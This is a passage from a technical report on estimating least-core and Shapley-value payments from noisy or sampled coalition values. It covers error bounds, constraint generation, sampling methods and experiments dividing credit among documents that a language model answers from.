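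The ranges are narrower when all players are alike, so that a coalition's value depends only on its size. Suppose two of six identical partners would earn 10, four would earn 40 and all six earn 80. Suppose also that the game is convex, so each new partner adds at least as much as the one before. The third and fourth together add 30, so the third adds at most 15. The fifth and sixth together add 40, so the fifth adds at most 20. The fourth then also adds at most 20, which means the third adds at least 10. A team of three must therefore earn between 20 and 25.

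All these ranges depend on an assumption that the known values can rarely confirm. Černý and colleagues describe an example by C. Seshadhri and Jan Vondrák in which the values of almost all coalitions are known and contradict the mirror-image property for costs, but removing any one of them removes the contradiction. So even when only one coalition's value is missing, the known values can be consistent with convexity although the full game isn't convex. Černý and colleagues also state that deciding whether known values are compatible with convexity is NP-complete in general. But they infer this from a result about coverage functions, a narrower family, and hardness for a narrower family doesn't imply hardness for a wider one.

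### From wrong values to a wrong deficit

Once the head has a value for every coalition, she can compute a least core from her estimates. Harris and colleagues studied how far this least core can be from the true one. They scale the reward so that v(N) = 1 and assume that she knows this value exactly. Let v̂ be her estimate of v, and let ε* and ε̂ be the smallest deficits that any division can achieve under v and v̂, respectively.

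Their bound uses balanced distributions. These are ways to draw a coalition at random so that every player has the same chance, μ, of being in it. Drawing one of the three pairs of firms at random is balanced, with μ = 2/3. So is tossing a coin between A and BC, with μ = 1/2. Each is one of the timetables from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, with its weights scaled to add up to 1. For any estimates,

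|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max over balanced λ of Σ λ(S)|v(S) − v̂(S)|.

So the error in the deficit is at most the largest average error that any balanced distribution over coalitions gives.

The proof uses any balanced distribution, under which each player is in the drawn coalition with probability μ. The drawn coalition therefore receives μ on average, however the reward is divided. If its average value is higher than μ, some coalition must receive less than its value by at least the difference. By linear programming duality, the best distribution makes this difference exactly ε*. If we keep that distribution but replace the true values with the estimates, μ stays the same and the drawn coalition's average value changes by at most its average error, so ε̂ is at least ε* minus the average error. Exchanging the roles of v and v̂ gives the other direction.

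This proof allows negative payments, but Harris and colleagues' definition of the least core doesn't. The bound still holds if adding members never lowers a coalition's value, in the true game or the estimated one. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose A and B would each earn 1 alone, and every other coalition except the grand coalition would earn 0. If the estimates for A and B are 0.9 and the rest are right, the smallest deficit with non-negative payments changes from 0.5 to 0.4. That change of 0.1 is more than the largest average error under any balanced distribution, which is about 0.067.

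If no estimate is wrong by more than δ, any division in the estimated least core has a true deficit of at most ε* + 2δ. One δ covers the error in the estimated deficit, and the other covers the error in each coalition's own value.

For the three firms, suppose the head estimates AB at 50, AC at 60 and BC at 50, each wrong by 10. The division that gives every coalition the most slack is then about (43.3, 33.3, 43.3). With the true values it would be (50, 40, 30), which gives every coalition a slack of 30. Under the estimated division, A and B together receive 76.7, only 16.7 more than the 60 they could really earn. Her errors therefore reduce the smallest slack by 13.3, within the loss of up to 20 that the result allows. Nobody leaves, but C receives 13.3 too much and A and B each receive 6.7 too little.

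### A few wrong coalitions

The 2δ result depends on the worst estimate, so it helps little when values are either 0 or 1 and a single mistake means an error of 1. Harris and colleagues give an example in which even a small number of mistakes can do substantial harm.

Suppose ten players form two groups of five, and a coalition earns 1 if it contains the whole first group and 0 otherwise. Paying everything to the first group is stable, so ε* is 0. Now suppose the estimates also give a value of 1 to every coalition that contains the whole second group. The estimates are wrong only for coalitions that contain the whole second group but not the whole first group, which are 31 of the 1,023 coalitions, or about 3%. But each group now seems able to earn the whole reward alone, and one of them must receive ½ or less, so ε̂ is ½. If the head splits the reward equally between the groups, the first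 receives half of what it could earn alone.

The paper prints "and" where this example needs "or". With "and", only the grand coalition would appear to earn anything. The estimates would still be wrong for 31 coalitions, but the deficit would stay at 0.

The balanced bound explains why a small number of errors can have a large effect. Tossing a coin to choose between the two groups gives a balanced distribution that picks a wrongly valued coalition half the time, although only 3% of coalitions have wrong values. The bound is loose in this example. Some balanced distributions put 5/6 of their weight on the wrongly valued coalitions, so the bound on the change is 0.83, while the actual change is 0.5. The bound based only on the largest error is 1. To use the balanced bound, the head needs some idea of which coalitions she has valued wrongly, which she often won't have.

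If the true game is convex, the head can estimate only the coalitions along one order of arrival and pay the resulting marginal vector. Harris and colleagues show that no coalition then falls short by more than twice the sum of the errors along that order. With 20 players she needs only 19 estimates, but if each were wrong by 1, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of 38, compared with 2 for a least core computed from a full set of equally accurate estimates. If the estimated game is itself convex, paying any of its marginal vectors leaves no coalition short by more than δ.

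### Why noise makes a thin core look empty

Even estimates that are right on average tend to make a game look less stable than it is. Suppose three players have v(S) = |S|, so one player earns 1, two earn 2 and all three earn 3. The only stable division is (1, 1, 1).

Grabisch and Lorenzini note that the Bondareva–Shapley condition needs checking only for minimal balanced collections, which stop being balanced if any coalition is dropped. Besides the grand coalition, a three-player game has five of them: the three single players, the three pairs, and three that combine one player with the pair of the other two. In this game each of the five has a weighted value of exactly 3, the same as the grand coalition, so even a slight error that raises any of these values makes the core look empty.

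Suppose the head knows the single players' values and the total, but her estimate of each pair's value is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. One overestimated pair is enough to make the core look empty, because the estimated values of that pair and the remaining player sum to 2.3 + 1 = 3.3, more than the total of 3. The core looks non-empty only if all three estimates are too low, which has probability 1/8. The estimated deficit is then 0. It is 0.3 when all three are too high and 0.15 in the other six of the eight cases. The average estimated deficit is therefore 0.15, although the errors average zero and the true deficit is zero. If the estimates for all six smaller coalitions had independent normal errors with mean zero and equal variance, the core would look empty about 90% of the time.

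The same bias appears in any game. The smallest deficit is the largest of many weighted sums, one for each balanced distribution. Errors raise some of these sums and lower others, and the largest tends to be one that was raised. The average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, so errors that average zero can't lower the expected deficit and usually raise it. Shapley values don't have this problem because each is a fixed weighted sum, so these errors cancel on average.

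In this example, reducing the errors doesn't make the core look non-empty more often. With errors of 0.003 instead of 0.3, it would still look empty seven times out of eight, but the average deficit would be only 0.0015. The head should therefore check how large the estimated deficit is, not just whether it is positive. If it is larger than the largest error she thinks possible, the core really is empty. If it is smaller, a stable division may exist. The three firms are much safer because they can give every coalition a slack of 30, so their core can't look empty if no estimate is wrong by more than 30.

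Leaving coalitions out biases the deficit downwards, as Harris and colleagues point out, because any missing coalition might have had a larger shortfall. An organiser with noisy estimates for a sample of coalitions has both this bias and the upward bias from noise, and can't assume that they cancel. If she can measure each coalition several times, she should average its measurements before computing the deficit, because averaging deficits from separate rounds would keep the upward bias however many rounds she ran.

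## Computing payments when there are too many coalitions to check

Suppose a search engine answers a question from 32 web pages and wants to divide the reward among their creators. The pages form more than four billion coalitions. Unlike the department head, who had only her file of past projects, the search engine can estimate any coalition's value by asking a language model to answer from those pages alone. But each estimate costs money, and a linear program with one condition per coalition is too large for an ordinary computer's memory.

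Linear programming duality implies that the conditions for some set of at most n coalitions determine the smallest deficit. A program with only the right 32 coalitions would therefore give the same deficit as the full one, but finding those coalitions is difficult.

### Adding underpaid coalitions one at a time

Constraint generation solves the program for a short list of coalitions, then searches for a coalition that does worse under the resulting payments than any on the list. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and solves again. Otherwise, it stops. L. A. Wolsey described a version for the core in 1976, and Harris and colleagues use the method for web pages.

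For the three firms, the list can start with the single firms, which earn 0 alone. Paying each firm 40 gives them the most slack. The search then checks the pairs. AB receives 80 and could earn 60 alone, so its slack is 20, less than 40, and it joins the list. With AB on the list, the best possible slack is 30, which requires paying C 30 and leaves 90 for A and B. Several splits of the 90 qualify, so the method needs a rule for ties. Choosing the split with the smallest sum of squared payments gives A and B 45 each.

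| Round | Coalitions on the list | Payments (A, B, C) | Smallest slack on the list | Smallest slack anywhere | Coalition to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | (40, 40, 40) | 40 | 20 | AB |
| 2 | A, B, C, AB | (45, 45, 30) | 30 | 25 | AC |
| 3 | A, B, C, AB, AC | (50, 40, 30) | 30 | 30 | none |

The last row is the least-core division from the start of the report, and the program never included a condition for BC. The search still had to value BC, so the method saved one condition but no valuations. It saves valuations only if the search can find underpaid coalitions without valuing every coalition.

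If the search always finds the coalition with the least slack, the organiser can stop early and know how far the current division's slack might be from the best possible. After round 2, the firms have a division with a slack of 25, and no division can have a slack above 30, because adding conditions cannot raise the best slack.

This is also why the deficit on a partial list is too low. In the treasure game, if payments can't be negative, the program gives a deficit of 0 when the list has only one or two of the three pairs, and the true deficit of ⅓ only when it has all three.

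When every coalition earns either 1 or 0 and adding members never hurts, only the conditions for minimal winning coalitions matter. These are the coalitions that stop winning if any member leaves. Harris and colleagues proved that a search that always returns the worst-paid winning coalition needs to run only once more than the number of minimal winning coalitions missing from the starting list, so a good guess at that list saves work. In the treasure game, for example, if the list starts with one pair, two pairs are missing and the third search finds nothing to add.

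The difficulty of the search depends on the game. In a convex game, a coalition's slack x(S) − v(S) is a submodular function, meaning that an extra player raises it by no more in a larger coalition than in a smaller one. Computers can minimise such functions in a manageable number of steps. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025) explain in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* that the search fixes one player who is in the coalition and one who isn't, and repeats this for every such pair, or 380 times for 20 players. Their own method for convex games finds the smallest deficit with fewer look-ups of coalition values than earlier methods, by a factor of n³. No known method searches quickly in every game, so most searches rely on random draws or educated guesses.

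### Random samples, shrinking ellipsoids and small corrections

The simplest alternative, from Yan and Procaccia's *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (2021), is to draw coalitions at random, value each one, and solve the sampled linear program once, with no search. Their bound on the number of draws has the same form as the one Balkanski and colleagues proved for fixed records, (n + log(1/Δ))/δ² times a constant, but it also covers games with an empty core. With probability at least 1 − Δ, at most a share δ of coalitions falls short by more than the true smallest deficit. This guarantee holds without knowing the true deficit, because the sampled program has fewer conditions, so its deficit can't be larger, and a coalition within the sampled deficit is also within the true one.

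Here the organiser chooses how to sample coalitions, so giving each one an equal chance of being sampled extends the guarantee to all coalitions. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the approximation experiments on three datasets with 9, 13 and 16 features as players. As the sample grew from 1% to 15% of all the conditions, the payments met a larger share of them. They also found the method sensitive to how they scored the models whose accuracy served as the coalition value.

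Like constraint generation, the ellipsoid method repeatedly searches for an underpaid coalition, but it has a guaranteed limit on the number of rounds. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is sure to contain the answer, and tests the payments at its centre. If some coalition is underpaid there, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid where that coalition would be paid no more, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. In each round, Harris and colleagues search by sampling about a constant times log(n/Δ)/δ coalitions. The number of rounds grows roughly as n², so the total number of samples is about n²/δ, compared with n/δ² for Yan and Procaccia's bound.

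By that comparison, the ellipsoid method needs fewer valuations when δ is below 1/n, or 5% for 20 players. But the control engineers' formula for sampled programs also applies to the sampled least core. Fixing the total removes one unknown and the deficit adds one, so 20 players still need 920 samples. By that formula, plain sampling needs fewer valuations at every δ once there are more than a few players, ignoring constant factors. Harris and colleagues consider the ellipsoid method too slow for practical use.

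| Method | Coalitions to value | With 20 players, δ = Δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled program, Yan and Procaccia's bound | (n + log(1/Δ))/δ² × a constant | 9,200 × a constant |
| Sampled program, engineers' formula | (2/δ)(log(1/Δ) + n) | 920 |
| Ellipsoid method | log(n/Δ)/δ × a constant, in each of roughly n² rounds | 120 × a constant per round |
| Constraint generation with random search, at most T rounds | log(T/Δ)/δ per round | 143 per round if T = 64 |

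Yan and Procaccia also proved a bound on the sample size that grows with log n if the organiser accepts a further small shortfall for each coalition. Like the similar bound for fixed records, it requires a very large sample for groups of ordinary size.

Even a sampled program takes time to solve when it has many thousands of conditions. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) avoids linear programs. Its simplest method starts from an equal split and checks one coalition at a time. If the coalition is short, the method divides the shortfall equally among its members, then adjusts everyone's payments to restore the total.

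Suppose the three firms want every coalition to have a slack of 30. Gemp and colleagues don't allow negative deficits, but the arithmetic is the same. Under the equal split, AB gets 80 and needs 90, so A and B each receive 5 more. The total is now 130, and taking a third of the extra 10 from each firm leaves (41.7, 41.7, 36.7). AC then gets 78.3 and needs 80, so A and C receive the next correction. After four passes through the pairs, the payments are about (45.7, 41.5, 32.9), and further passes bring them closer to (50, 40, 30).

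A second version corrects for a random batch of coalitions at each step. After T steps, its expected shortfall is of order T^(−1/4), so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps. Both versions need a target deficit, so an organiser who doesn't know the smallest one has to try several. A third version adjusts the deficit along with the payments. Its error measure shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

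Gemp and colleagues tested the third version on 2,500 weighted voting games with 100 players. They compared it with linear programs built from 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions, gave both methods the same running time, and scored both on the same 50,000 sampled coalitions. Their method had smaller deficits on average, but the linear programs sometimes did better when the winning threshold was close to half of the total weight. The score is least informative for high thresholds. If each player has an even chance of being in a test coalition, hardly any of the 50,000 would reach a threshold of 80% of the total weight, so almost any division would look stable.

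### Dividing credit among documents

Harris and colleagues compared constraint generation with random sampling on questions that a language model answers from 10 or 32 documents. A coalition of documents earns 1 if Google's Gemini 3 Flash, instructed to ignore its prior knowledge, answers the question correctly from those documents alone, and 0 otherwise. Each valuation takes two calls to the model, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer.

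They used two sets of questions. The first, BrowseComp-Plus, is an existing test of web research. Its gold documents are each supposed to be enough to answer the question, its evidence documents to each contain part of the answer, and its negative documents to be irrelevant or misleading. But only 64% of the gold documents led to a correct answer on their own. Some didn't contain the answer, and some negative documents contained useful facts. Because of these problems, they also had Gemini 3 Pro write questions that a model could answer only from one gold document or from a combination of 2 to 10 evidence documents. Every gold document in this synthetic set is enough to answer its question on its own.

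Each method could value at most 4,096 coalitions, which would take 8,192 calls. Random sampling used the whole budget. Constraint generation searched in batches of 64 coalitions and stopped when a batch contained no underpaid one. It either drew the coalitions at random or prompted the language model to predict which ones the payments treated worst. The researchers also tried prompting the model to propose the payments directly.

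To score the payments, they drew another 4,096 coalitions at random and calculated how far each coalition's total payment fell short of its value. They took the 99th percentile of these shortfalls instead of the largest, because a single answer the model gave from memory could make a worthless coalition appear to earn 1. They repeated the experiment on 32 questions from each set.

| Method, 32 documents | Model calls | 99th-percentile deficit |
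|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8,192 | About 0.64 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.48 on the synthetic set |
| Constraint generation, random search | Median of about 2,200 on BrowseComp-Plus, with similar savings on the synthetic set | About 0.64 and 0.47 |
| Constraint generation, model-guided search | Medians of 64 to 145 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Asking the model for the payments | 1 | Within about 20% of random sampling on BrowseComp-Plus, 10% on the synthetic set |

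Constraint generation with random search did as well as random sampling on BrowseComp-Plus with about a quarter of the calls. It uses fewer calls because it can stop once the payments have settled, while random sampling keeps valuing coalitions.

The deficits are high partly because these games have no stable division. If one gold document is enough to answer the question, and a separate set of evidence documents is also enough, the smallest possible deficit is at least 0.5, as in the example with two groups of five players.

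Model-guided search was much faster but less reliable. On one BrowseComp-Plus question it reached 0.50 in 104 to 128 calls, while random sampling ended at 0.62. On a BrowseComp-Plus question with ten documents, it finished about 0.31 above random sampling. It paid only about 12% to 25% of the documents and at most 2% of the negative ones, but it left up to 47% of the gold documents unpaid. The model suggests only coalitions it predicts to be valuable, so the program leaves out the others.

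Random sampling had the opposite problem. It paid 77% of the documents, including 72% of the negative ones, and missed only 3.6% of the gold ones. A random coalition of 32 documents has about 16 members, so a gold document nearly always appears with several irrelevant ones. If the only coalition on the list contains one gold and one negative document, and it answers the question, then paying the whole reward to either document satisfies the coalition's constraint. Valuing the gold document alone would rule out paying the negative one everything, but random draws almost never produce a single document. Starting the list with all the single documents takes 64 calls, and Harris and colleagues found that constraint generation then converged quickly.

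With ten documents there are only 1,022 coalitions to check, so the researchers could value them all and use the true largest shortfall. Constraint generation with a model-guided start and search came within 0.01 of the best deficit on more than 90% of questions in fewer than 100 calls. This result is the strongest evidence that the method finds nearly the right deficit, because the score covers every coalition.

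### What the held-out score measures

With 32 documents, the score is reliable for typical coalitions. The 4,096 held-out coalitions test whether payments fitted to some coalitions also suit others, and there are enough of them to estimate a 1% share of coalitions to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The stopping rule guarantees less. With batches of 64 and up to 64 rounds, the bound in the table above gives 95% confidence only that at most about 11% of random coalitions fall short by more than the smallest deficit.

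But the score can miss a large shortfall. Suppose one gold document answers a question alone, and ten evidence documents answer it only when all ten are present. If the gold document is paid the whole reward, the ten get nothing, although together they could earn all of it. A random coalition includes all ten without the gold document with probability 1/2,048, so about two of the 4,096 held-out coalitions would show a shortfall of 1. The 99th percentile excludes the worst 40 or so, so these payments would get a perfect score of 0.

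Small coalitions are almost absent too, as they were among the department head's random teams. Only about one random coalition in eight million has two documents or fewer. A platform could value all 32 single documents and all 496 pairs with 1,056 calls and report their largest shortfall separately.

The other weakness is that the same model values both the coalitions that set the payments and the ones that grade them. Suppose Gemini can answer a question correctly whatever documents it sees. Each document then appears able to earn the whole reward alone, and the program splits the reward equally. The held-out values contain the same mistake, so the score doesn't reflect that only one document had the answer. A low score therefore shows only that the payments fit the model's estimates. How well they fit the creators' real contributions depends on the errors in those estimates, and the bound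 on balanced distributions can limit the effect of these errors only if someone has measured them.

Harris and colleagues used a single language model for all the valuations, though they expect similar results with others. They also found it hard to write questions that require combining documents, because models can often guess the answer from part of the evidence. A second model or human readers could value a few hundred of the held-out coalitions, which would test the first model's valuations without repeating the whole experiment.

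### Choosing one division from many

Even a perfect search may find many equally good divisions. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two "distractors" add 5 each. A coalition also earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. The useful players could therefore earn 100 on their own and the distractors 10, but all six together earn only 50. The two groups must together accept 60 less than they could earn separately, and the largest shortfall is smallest when each group accepts 30 less. Every least-core division thus pays the useful players 70 in total and the distractors −20, and the divisions differ only in how they split these totals within each group.

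The least core doesn't determine how to divide payments among the distractors or among the useful players. In the test, the linear-programming solver paid one distractor 5 and the other −25, although the two are identical. Choosing the least-core payments with the smallest sum of squares gives each distractor −10 and each useful player 17.5, which hides the differences between the useful players. The nucleolus, which also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, pays the useful players 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5, which is each player's own contribution plus 7.5.

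The three firms face the same choice if negative deficits count as zero, because their least core is then the whole hexagon.

| Rule for choosing | Payments (A, B, C) | Smallest slack |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever corner the solver returns, for example | (80, 40, 0) | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | (40, 40, 40) | 20 |
| Average of the corners | (45, 40, 35) | 25 |
| Centre of the hexagon's area | (46.7, 39.7, 33.6) | 26.4 |
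| Nucleolus | (50, 40, 30) | 30 |

The usual rule in machine learning, used by Yan and Procaccia and by Harris and colleagues, is to choose the payments with the smallest sum of squares. This always gives one answer and treats identical players alike, but it pulls the payments towards equality whatever the players contribute. It also needs a second program, which Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado write out with a condition for every coalition. As Harris and colleagues point out, this brings back the problem that sampling was supposed to avoid. The second program can also have no solution. If the sample from the treasure game contains only two of the pairs, the first program gives a deficit of 0, and no division meets all three pairs' conditions at that deficit. Using the sampled conditions in both programs, as Harris and colleagues did in their experiments, avoids this.

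The nucleolus suits an organiser who cares about stability, but it is much harder to estimate from samples. Yan and Procaccia proved that, with nine or more players, any deterministic method that accurately estimates most coalitions' shortfalls under the nucleolus needs a number of samples that doubles with every three players added. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be easier.

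Kera and colleagues compute an approximation that they call the entropic least core. It replaces the largest shortfall with

η log Σ exp((v(S) − x(S))/η),

where the sum covers every coalition except the empty one and N. For a small η, the worst shortfalls dominate the sum, and the result exceeds the largest one by at most η log(2ⁿ − 2). A computer can lower this quantity step by step, by raising the payments of players who appear most often in underpaid coalitions. There is one best division for each η, and it approaches the nucleolus as η shrinks. On a 16-player game, the method took about 5 seconds. The usual sequence of linear programs averaged 36 minutes in the runs that finished, and half of the runs hit a one-hour limit. But both methods need the value of all 65,534 coalitions, so they don't help when each valuation is expensive.

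Sampling is especially damaging when some players are harmful. In the six-player example, suppose the program includes the conditions for all 62 coalitions except the one made up of the four useful players. Without that coalition, every player adds its own amount, so the program reports a deficit of 0 and pays each distractor 5 instead of imposing a penalty of 10.

Kera and colleagues found a milder version of this in 60 games with 10 or 14 players. They scored from 0 to 1 how well each method's payments singled out the harmful players. With all the coalitions, the smallest-squares rule and the entropic method both scored 1, and the Shapley value scored 0.79. With a tenth of the coalitions, the smallest-squares rule fell to 0.88 and the entropic method to 0.86, but both still scored 0.98 at singling out the useful players. With half of the coalitions, the entropic method correctly ordered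 96% of pairs of harmful players by harm, against 43% for the smallest-squares rule.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026), a companion paper, proves a bound that holds for every least-core division. Let D be a group of players, C all the others, and ε* the smallest deficit. C must receive at least v(C) − ε*, so D can receive at most v(N) − v(C) + ε*. If adding D to C lowers the total, D therefore receives less than ε*, even if it helps in most smaller coalitions and so has a high Shapley value.

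Experiments on image classifiers tested this, with patches of a picture as players and the classifier's score for one label as the coalition value. In one experiment, every training picture of a dog and 30% of the cat pictures had a red marker. The marker raised the score for "cat" when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. On most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the rest of the picture lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still received 3.60 from the Shapley value and 0.85 from the least core, so the least core reduced the undeserved credit without removing it.

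The marker experiment had 64 patches and used 6,400 random coalitions, plus the empty and full ones. The theorem relies on the condition for C, the whole picture without the marker, which a random sample of that size will almost never include. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the experiment's results, although they agree with it. An organiser who already suspects a particular group could add the condition for the coalition of everyone else, which would take one more valuation.

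An organiser might also want to see the whole range of stable divisions before choosing one. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* estimates the core by giving each player a random weight and finding the stable division with the largest weighted total. For the three firms, weights of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the corner (80, 40, 0), and other weights lead to other corners. Every division in the region between the corners found so far is stable, but divisions outside it may be stable too.

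In a test game with eight players and 1,405 corners, 1,000 random weightings found about 543 corners in two seconds, and the region between them covered 97% of the core's volume. Another family of games has only two corners per player, but random weightings rarely reach some of them. Covering half of the volume was quick, but covering 95% took about 200 times as many weightings. The average of the corners found estimates the central division in the third row of the table. But each of these linear programs includes the condition for every coalition, and the organiser must know all the values, so the method helps choose a division only in games small enough to write down in full.

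## Estimating Shapley values from partial or noisy data

An organiser who cares more about fair pay than about departures can use the Shapley value, which reacts to bad data quite differently from the core. A least-core division depends on whichever coalitions look worst paid, so one wrong value can change everybody's payment. In the Shapley value, every coalition has a fixed weight. For firm A, the weights give

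φ_A = v(ABC)/3 + [v(A) − v(BC)]/3 + [v(AB) − v(C)]/6 + [v(AC) − v(B)]/6 = 40 − 13⅓ + 10 + 8⅓ = 45.

If the estimated value of AB is 6 too high, A's payment is 1 too high, whatever the other values are. The estimated payments, unlike an estimate of the smallest deficit, are therefore unbiased when the errors in the coalition values average zero.

The same reasoning applies when the values themselves vary. If each pair's value is 40 above or below its average, A's Shapley value for a single year ranges from 18.3 to 71.7. Its average over the eight cases is 45, which is the Shapley value of the average game. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, prove this equality for any number of players. It holds because each payment is a sum of contributions with fixed weights, so the average payment is the same weighted sum of the average contributions.

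Computing Shapley values from average coalition values gives the right average amounts of money but not the right average percentages. If the total is 80 or 160 with equal chance and the pairs' values are fixed, A's Shapley value is 39.6% of the total in a bad year and 36.5% in a good one. Those shares average 38.0%, but A's average Shapley value of 45 is 37.5% of the average total of 120.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in any one case. Suppose the firms measure the pairs in a single year and then fix the payments permanently. In one of the eight cases, A and B would receive 58.3 together, although they average 60 on their own. If the game isn't convex, even the exact Shapley value may be blocked, as when the three firms earn only 80 together, and more data can't fix that.

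### Sampling by joining order or by size

A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add over all joining orders, so an organiser who can value any coalition, but not all of them, can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, she values the coalition each time a player joins and records how much that player adds. She then averages these amounts for each player. For the three firms, the amount A adds in one random order has a standard deviation of about 33.5, so averaging over 45 orders reduces the typical error to about 5. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

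Each valuation in this method serves only two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. Another method uses every valuation for everybody. In a random order, player i is equally likely to have 0, 1, …, n − 1 others in front of it. If there are k of them, they are equally likely to be any k of the other n − 1 players. For each k, i's average contribution is therefore the average value of the coalitions of size k + 1 that include i, minus the average value of the coalitions of size k that don't. Write mⱼ for the average value of coalitions of size j with i, and wⱼ for those without. Averaging over the n possible values of k gives

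φᵢ = (1/n)[(m₁ + … + mₙ) − (w₀ + … + wₙ₋₁)].

For A, the averages with it are 0, 55 and 120, and those without it are 0, 0 and 40, so φ_A = (175 − 40)/3 = 45. Balkanski and colleagues sample accordingly. They draw a size from 0 to n, then a random coalition of that size, and fill in the averages. (They print the estimator without the division by n, which would pay the three firms 360 instead of 120.)

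Reusing valuations can reduce accuracy. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) studies a close relative of this method that adds up all the sampled values, with positive weights for coalitions that include the player and negative weights for the rest. Its error grows with the size of the coalition values, whereas the error from sampling joining orders depends on the differences in value between neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller.

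### Fitting a simple model first

Witter and colleagues get both advantages by using linearity again. They choose a game f whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then add these to sampled estimates of the Shapley values of the remainder v − f. Suppose f is an induced subgraph game on the three firms, in which the pairs earn 60, 50 and 40 and all three earn 150. Each firm's Shapley value in f is half the total of its two pairs, so the values are 55, 50 and 45. The remainder is −30 for the grand coalition and 0 for all the others, which takes 10 from each firm and leaves (45, 40, 35). When f is close to v, the remainder is small, and so is the error from sampling it.

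In practice f has to be learned from sampled coalitions, and it will fit those better than the others. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, fit f to nine of them, estimate the remainder from the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Their error bound requires k²n/(εδ) valuations for n players and k parts, where δ is the chance of failure and ε scales the permitted squared error relative to how badly f fits. With ten parts, 20 players, and ε and δ both at 5%, that is 800,000 valuations when there are only about a million coalitions, so the experiments are a better guide than the bound.

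The experiments used eight datasets with 12 to 101 players. The players were the inputs of a prediction model, and a coalition's value was the model's prediction with every input outside the coalition set to a baseline value. Each method could make 40 valuations per player.

| Method | Average squared error, relative to the true values |
|---|---|
| Random joining orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 |
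| Regression on sampled coalitions (Kernel SHAP) | 0.00088 |
| Regression with better-chosen samples (Leverage SHAP) | 0.00046 |
| Linear f plus the remainder | 0.00054 |
| Decision-tree f plus the remainder | 0.00014 |

Relative to a typical payment, these figures are errors of about 1% for the tree version and 4% for joining orders. The tree version beat Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight datasets. On the four larger datasets, the values came from a model made of decision trees, which favours a tree f, but the tree version also won on three of the four datasets that used neural networks. With much smaller samples, it did worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from.

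The two regression methods rest on a result that Charnes and three co-authors published in 1988. The Shapley value is the efficient division that minimizes a weighted sum of the coalitions' squared slacks. For three players the weights are equal. The squared slacks of the six smaller coalitions total 7,600 under the Shapley value, (45, 40, 35), and 7,700 under (50, 40, 30), the division that makes the smallest slack as large as possible.

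Witter and colleagues also added normally distributed noise to every valuation and compared the results with the true Shapley values. The tree version kept the lowest error, and its lead was largest when the noise was small. A fitted model can average noise over many coalitions, but some error always remains. If someone values every coalition of 20 players once, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and knows the full group's value exactly, each Shapley value has an error of about 0.075σ. Errors in valuing the player alone and the group without that player cause 89% of the variance. Valuing all 40 such coalitions ten times each would cut the error to about 0.029σ.

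### Records that nobody chose

The department head can't choose which coalitions to value. Balkanski and colleagues asked how closely she could estimate the Shapley values from a file in which every coalition was equally likely to appear. They start with the average value of the coalitions that include a player, minus the average value of those that don't. This difference is the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every coalition size equally. The two match if each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition, but they can differ in other games. For the three firms, the differences are 47.5, 42.5 and 37.5, which total 127.5 instead of 120.

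The gap can be much wider for larger groups. With 20 staff, nearly all random teams have 6 to 14 members, but 55% of the weight in a Shapley value is on contributions to teams outside that range, and the file contains very little data on those teams.

Estimation error is limited if a player's contribution can't change much with the size of the coalition. Balkanski and colleagues proved this for costs where the amount a player adds never rises as the coalition grows. The curvature κ measures how far that amount can fall, so adding a player to all the others costs at least 1 − κ times what that player would cost alone.

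Suppose κ is ½ and the difference for one phone app is 10. The app then adds between 10 and 20 on average to teams of fewer than about n/2 apps, and between 5 and 10 to larger teams. Its Shapley value averages these contributions over all team sizes, so it lies between 7.5 and 15. Multiplying the difference by (2 − κ)/(2√(1 − κ)) gives an estimate of 10.6, which is within a factor of 1.41 of the Shapley value.

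In general, the estimate is within a factor of √(1 − κ) of the Shapley value, apart from a small sampling error. No method can guarantee a better factor from such a file. Balkanski and colleagues constructed two cost functions that agree on almost every random coalition, but one player's Shapley value differs between them by a factor of about 1 − κ. If each player joins independently with a probability other than one half, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 1 − κ.

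As κ approaches 1, the guarantee disappears, and they showed that no other constant factor can replace it. Suppose 50 customers need a service that costs 1 in total, however many of them use it, and another 50 need one that costs 100. Nearly every random coalition includes people from both groups, so every cost in the file is 101. Someone who predicts 101 for the next coalition will almost certainly be right. But the Shapley values are 0.02 for one group and 2 for the other, and the file doesn't show who is in which group. An equal split would charge customers of the cheaper service about 50 times their Shapley value.

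These costs are coverage functions, in which each player needs a set of items and a coalition pays once for each item that any member needs. Coverage functions are learnable, meaning that a computer can approximately predict the cost of most new coalitions from a manageable amount of data. So good predictions for typical coalitions are not enough to find Shapley values. An organiser who could choose which coalitions to observe would only need the cost of each player alone.

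### Dividing what the records contain

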